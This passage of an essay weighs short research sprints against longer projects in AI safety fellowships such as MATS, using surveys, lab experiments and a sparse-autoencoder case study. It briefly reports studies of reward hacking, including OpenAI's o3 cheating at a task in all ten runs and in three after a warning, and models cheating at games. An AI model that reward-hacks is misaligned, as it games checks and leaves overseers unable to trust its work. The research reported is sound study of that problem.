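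Apart Research tells these career stories and three others in its November 2025 fundraising post. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the Fellowship saved him one and a half to two years. Philip Quirke had no experience in AI before Apart and now leads safety research at a company. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding an AI security company. These three credit the Fellowship or their time at Apart generally, so their accounts are little evidence of the weekend's effect on its own.

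Apart chose all six because they succeeded, and it was asking for money when it published them. People who spent months in the programme and then left the field are missing. Some successes are probably missing too. Apart kept little data on people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it about other career changes. A fairer test would follow teams that narrowly got into the Studio and teams that narrowly missed it, and compare what their members were doing two years later.

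## Do sprints teach more, or produce more that lasts, than longer projects?

Nanda reports that the median participant in his exploration phase rates it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The nearest figures for a longer project come from the ten-week research phase of winter 2023-24, when Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how much they had improved. On average, they reported gains of 1.53 points out of 10 in technical depth, 1.93 in breadth of knowledge and 1.35 in research taste.

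These ratings don't show which format teaches more, because they measure different things. Nanda's figure is a ratio that covers everything people got from the five weeks, including contacts and a chance at the research phase. Someone whose alternative was a dull job could truthfully answer "twice as valuable" after learning very little. The MATS figures are points on a scale and don't account for what the fellows would have learned elsewhere. Without MATS, 24% expected to do alignment research alone and 13% expected to take classes, so many would have improved anyway. The groups also overlap, since ten of the 63 fellows had just done Nanda's sprint.

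Mentoring also makes the comparison harder. In the research phase, 38% of fellows called their mentor the most valuable part of the programme, and the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each fellow. Some of what fellows learned in ten weeks may have come from those conversations rather than the project's length. A fair test would give people from both formats the same unfamiliar research problem afterwards and have someone who did not know each person's format grade the results.

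### What the Munich experiments found

Laboratory experiments can at least assign people to conditions at random. *Behavioral Aspects in Project Management* (Lieberum, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes two experiments that compare traditional project management with "agile" sprints. An agile sprint is a short, fixed-length phase of a larger project, whereas a research sprint is a whole project.

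In the first experiment, 342 people, mostly business and engineering students, spent 15 minutes dragging sliders on a screen to specified positions. The task had five identical phases. Within each phase, every further slider earned slightly less, so the best plan was to spend three minutes on each phase. Some participants moved on automatically after three minutes, while others chose when to move on. In each condition, some participants also set themselves a target for every phase after the first. The table gives the average reward points in the four groups.

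| | No targets | Own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-minute phases | 19,961 | 20,315 |
| Free choice of when to move on | 18,938 | 17,822 |

People earned 5% more with fixed phases when they had no targets, and 14% more when they did. Those who could choose how long to spend on each phase stayed too long at the start. Without targets, they spent about four and a half minutes on the first phase and less on each one after it. Targets made this worse, because people aimed too high early on and then kept going until they reached them. They stopped exactly at their target 34% of the time and one slider short of it only 2% of the time.

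Many researchers will recognise the pattern from projects in which experiments used up the time meant for writing. But Lieberum designed the task so that phases of equal length were best, whereas in research one experiment may deserve ten times as long as another. The result also supports deadlines rather than short projects, since a team with twelve weeks can set deadlines within them.

The experiment's one rough measure of learning was how much faster participants got at placing sliders, and they improved at about the same rate in all four groups. So the fixed phases helped people divide their time better but did not make them learn faster. Placing sliders is too unlike research for us to learn much about research taste from this result, but it doesn't support the idea that time pressure speeds up learning.

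The second experiment used two tasks closer to real projects: a creative design task and a more structured search for a good business model. Agile working improved results on the design task but harmed them on the search task. It helped people reach an acceptable solution early, but it could lower the best results and lead to small improvements instead of radical ones. Lieberum therefore calls the effects ambiguous, and advises organisations to decide whether to use agile based on the project and how much risk they want to take.

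AI safety programmes want both kinds of result. Early, acceptable solutions suit a course meant to help every beginner finish something. But MATS expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants, according to Rocket and colleagues, so a method that lowers the best results could greatly reduce that impact. Still, the Munich participants worked on tasks designed by someone else, with payoffs fixed in advance, and neither experiment tested whether people become better researchers over several months.

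### How one sprint became a paper

One project from the winter 2023-24 training phase left a record at each stage, so we can see what the two weeks produced and what took longer. Researchers at Anthropic had already used sparse autoencoders to split one kind of layer in a language model into understandable features. In its sprint report, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, the team asked whether the same method would work on attention layers, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

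The team trained one autoencoder on a two-layer model overnight, using a single graphics card. They read through the first 50 features. About three quarters were ever active, and the team judged that 82% of those had a clear meaning. They studied three features closely. One predicts the word "board" by copying. If "blackboard" has already appeared and the text now reads "black", the feature becomes active and the model predicts that "board" will follow. When the team removed this feature, 82% of the damage to the model's predictions fell in places where "board" was the right answer. An automatic search then found 586 more features that seemed to copy in the same way.

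They ran out of time to fully trace how earlier parts of the model produce the "board" feature, and they did not determine whether several attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) were sharing one job.

An interim report, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, extended the method to every layer of a larger model. The full paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), followed in June 2024, about six months after the sprint, and covered models with up to 2 billion parameters. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them do several unrelated jobs. They also made progress on the open question of why models have so many heads that seem to do the same copying. Some of these heads specialise in cases where a long stretch of text matches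 an earlier one, and others in cases where only a short stretch does. They presented the paper at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference.

Some of the sprint's work went into the paper almost unchanged, including the check of the "board" feature on a million tokens. The main estimate also held up. The paper puts the share of understandable features in the two-layer model at 83%, based on 30 features. The share averaged 80% across the layers of GPT-2 Small, but was 66% in the one layer the team tested of a 2-billion-parameter model. Two weeks were enough to show that the method worked on a small model, but it took several more months to find out how well it worked on larger ones and to learn something new with it.

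Another MATS sprint on a similar subject led to a post on a personal blog, *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*. Its author applied autoencoders to the vectors that determine which earlier words a head attends to. In one test, the model had to complete the name "Dursley", which had appeared earlier in the text. Deleting a single feature cut the probability of the right continuation from 88% to under 1%. That is a striking result for two weeks' work, but the post leaves many questions open. The author had no time to look further into copying in GPT-2 Small, and could not find a clear difference between its copying heads. Kissane and colleagues later found one, but they studied different vectors, so more time may not be the only reason they succeeded.

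A sprint can also lead to more work on the same subject after the team drops the original experiment. In a January 2026 report, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh studied why models cheat at chess and tic-tac-toe. They did not plan to take those game environments further, but they did plan to keep researching why models misbehave, and they wrote more on the subject during their fellowship. Counting only the projects that continue would miss this kind of result.

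### How much credit should the sprint get?

In MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, Nanda helped 8 to 10 people who had not advanced to the research phase write papers based on their sprints. Those who do reach the research phase typically publish at least one paper at a leading machine-learning conference as joint first author. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on 36 fellows who worked for longer, in a four-month extension. Of these, 75% published their results as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Conferences accepted 57% of those.

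We can't tell from these numbers how much the sprints contributed, because each further stage brings more selection and support as well as more time. Nanda's research-phase fellows stood out in the sprint, and they then get months of supervision and the option of an extension. The fellows in the 2024 extension had already finished a ten-week research phase, and MATS had accepted 72% of those who applied to stay. People chosen this carefully might have published as much if they had started with a long project.

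The 8 to 10 people who did not advance are more informative, because their projects were good enough to build on even though their sprints were not among the best of the round. But Nanda helped them too, and the papers they wrote were not necessarily accepted by a conference. To isolate the effect of sprints, a programme could admit people first, then randomly assign half to start with several sprints and half to start with one long project. Both groups would have passed the same selection and had the same mentors, so comparing their work a year later would show which start was better.

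### The case against sprints

Steinhardt, like Liu and Gillespie, warns against giving up on ideas too soon, which a short deadline makes more likely. Lieberum's second experiment adds some support, since people working in short phases tended towards safer, smaller improvements.

A deadline may also reward results that are exciting but false. In a hypothetical sprint, 16 pairs each run 20 experiments in two weeks, all looking for effects that do not exist. If each experiment has a 5% chance of looking positive by accident, a pair has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result. About ten of the 16 pairs would have an exciting but false result to write up. Repeating the positive experiments would expose 19 in 20 of these false positives, but in a sprint every repeat takes time away from new experiments. Longer projects also produce false positives, probably more of them, so they have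 an advantage only if the team uses the extra time to check its results.

A week is often enough to find an effect but not to measure it well. In a one-week sprint on a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, a participant tried to reproduce an earlier finding that models engage in reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it). OpenAI's o3 model cheated in all 10 runs of one task. After the participant added a line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in 3 out of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. But with ten runs, the true rate after the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. The participant called the effect brittle and said they did not know what general lesson to draw.

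However, more time does not guarantee better checking. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* combines work from one of Nanda's sprints with later work. The researchers looked for small sets of features that are enough for a 9-billion-parameter model to do a task, such as predicting the output of a few lines of Python. They used what they learned to trick the model with a program that looked up a name that was in the data but in the wrong place. The correct output was an error message, to which the model assigned a probability of only about 8%.

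After the authors published the report online, one reader pointed out that it did not cite an earlier paper that had introduced a similar way of selecting parts of a model, and that it lacked a comparison with the usual, denser placement of autoencoders. The authors accepted both points, and the reader later called the work a notable achievement. Another reader, who was reusing the code, found a mistake in how it calculated averages. The authors had missed all three problems even though they had worked on the project for longer than the sprint. Publishing early brought in people who could find these problems, which is an argument for sprints as long as the authors go back and fix them.

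Some research hardly fits into a sprint. A study that follows people for six months can't be done in two weeks, and two weeks on a proof may produce nothing anyone else could use. A beginner can still do part of the work, such as proving a special case or testing a questionnaire on a few people, but that gives little practice at the hardest parts. If programmes relied on sprints to choose people, they would probably favour fields with quick experiments, like interpretability. That field already featured in 52% of the final presentations at MATS in winter 2023-24, and MATS planned to reduce its dominance. Most streams had no sprint that winter, so sprints did not cause the imbalance, but using more of them could make it harder to correct.

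Nanda answers several of these objections by saying that early projects are for practice, so a false result in a mini-project does little harm if the learner finds out why it was false. The few projects that learners continue can be checked properly later. *Steering RL Training*, which extends work from his autumn 2025 training phase, tests several ways of preventing reward hacking. It compares them with a model trained on a version of the task with no flaw to exploit, and marks which differences are statistically significant.

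This reply is convincing for practice projects that nobody grades. It is less convincing for the sprint at the end of the exploration phase, because a place in the research phase depends on the result. A pair that spends its last three days discovering that its main finding was an accident has done good research, but has less to present than a pair that never checked. Nanda values scepticism, but whether that removes the temptation to skip checks depends on how often he can tell from a write-up that one is missing.

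### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the coding and experimenting in a typical mini-project. As early as September 2025, Nanda was telling beginners that language models were better than them at mechanistic interpretability. For his application task that year, he prepared a file of tutorials, papers and the source code of common tools, about 600,000 tokens long, for applicants to give to a model. He recommended a model that was free at the time, so applicants who could pay for better tools had less of an advantage.

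In the mini-project on how a small model adds numbers, the learner gets less practice at debugging if an agent writes the code and tests each part of the network. They can still practise deciding what the results mean. They can write down what they expect before each experiment, read some of the raw outputs themselves, and design a test that could prove the agent's explanation wrong. For example, the part of the network the agent found may respond to the length of the numbers and not to their sum, and a learner who thinks of that can check it the same afternoon.

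Agents could make sprints better at teaching some of the skills that are slow to learn. If experiments that used to take a day take an hour, a two-week sprint will involve many more decisions about what to try next and when to give up. But learners get this practice only if they make the decisions themselves. Someone who asks the agent for a project, accepts its plan and submits its report may learn little beyond how to prompt an agent. There is still a case for doing the first few projects mostly by hand, because it is hard to notice a mistake in an experiment you could not have run yourself.

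A finished report is now weaker evidence about its author, because an agent can help with the skills it used to show: writing working code, getting through a technical problem and explaining the outcome. AI can also help people appear to have good judgment, since applicants who cheated with it did well on MATS's written test of research taste. But when everyone is allowed to use similar agents, as in Nanda's application task, a better choice of problem or a more careful check may still come from the person.

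A mentor can learn more by talking to the author for half an hour. Someone who directed the work should be able to explain why they dropped an approach, say which result they trust least and predict what would happen if they changed the experiment. The mentor can then run the changed experiment to check the prediction. A dated log of decisions would help too, although an agent could write a false one.

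Agents also make lack of time a weaker excuse for not checking results. With agents, the BlueDot participant could do several hundred runs instead of ten, limited mainly by the cost of computing. But agents make it just as easy to try more ideas. A pair that runs 200 experiments instead of 20, again looking for effects that do not exist, should expect about ten false positives instead of one, and ruling them out will take much of the time the agents saved.
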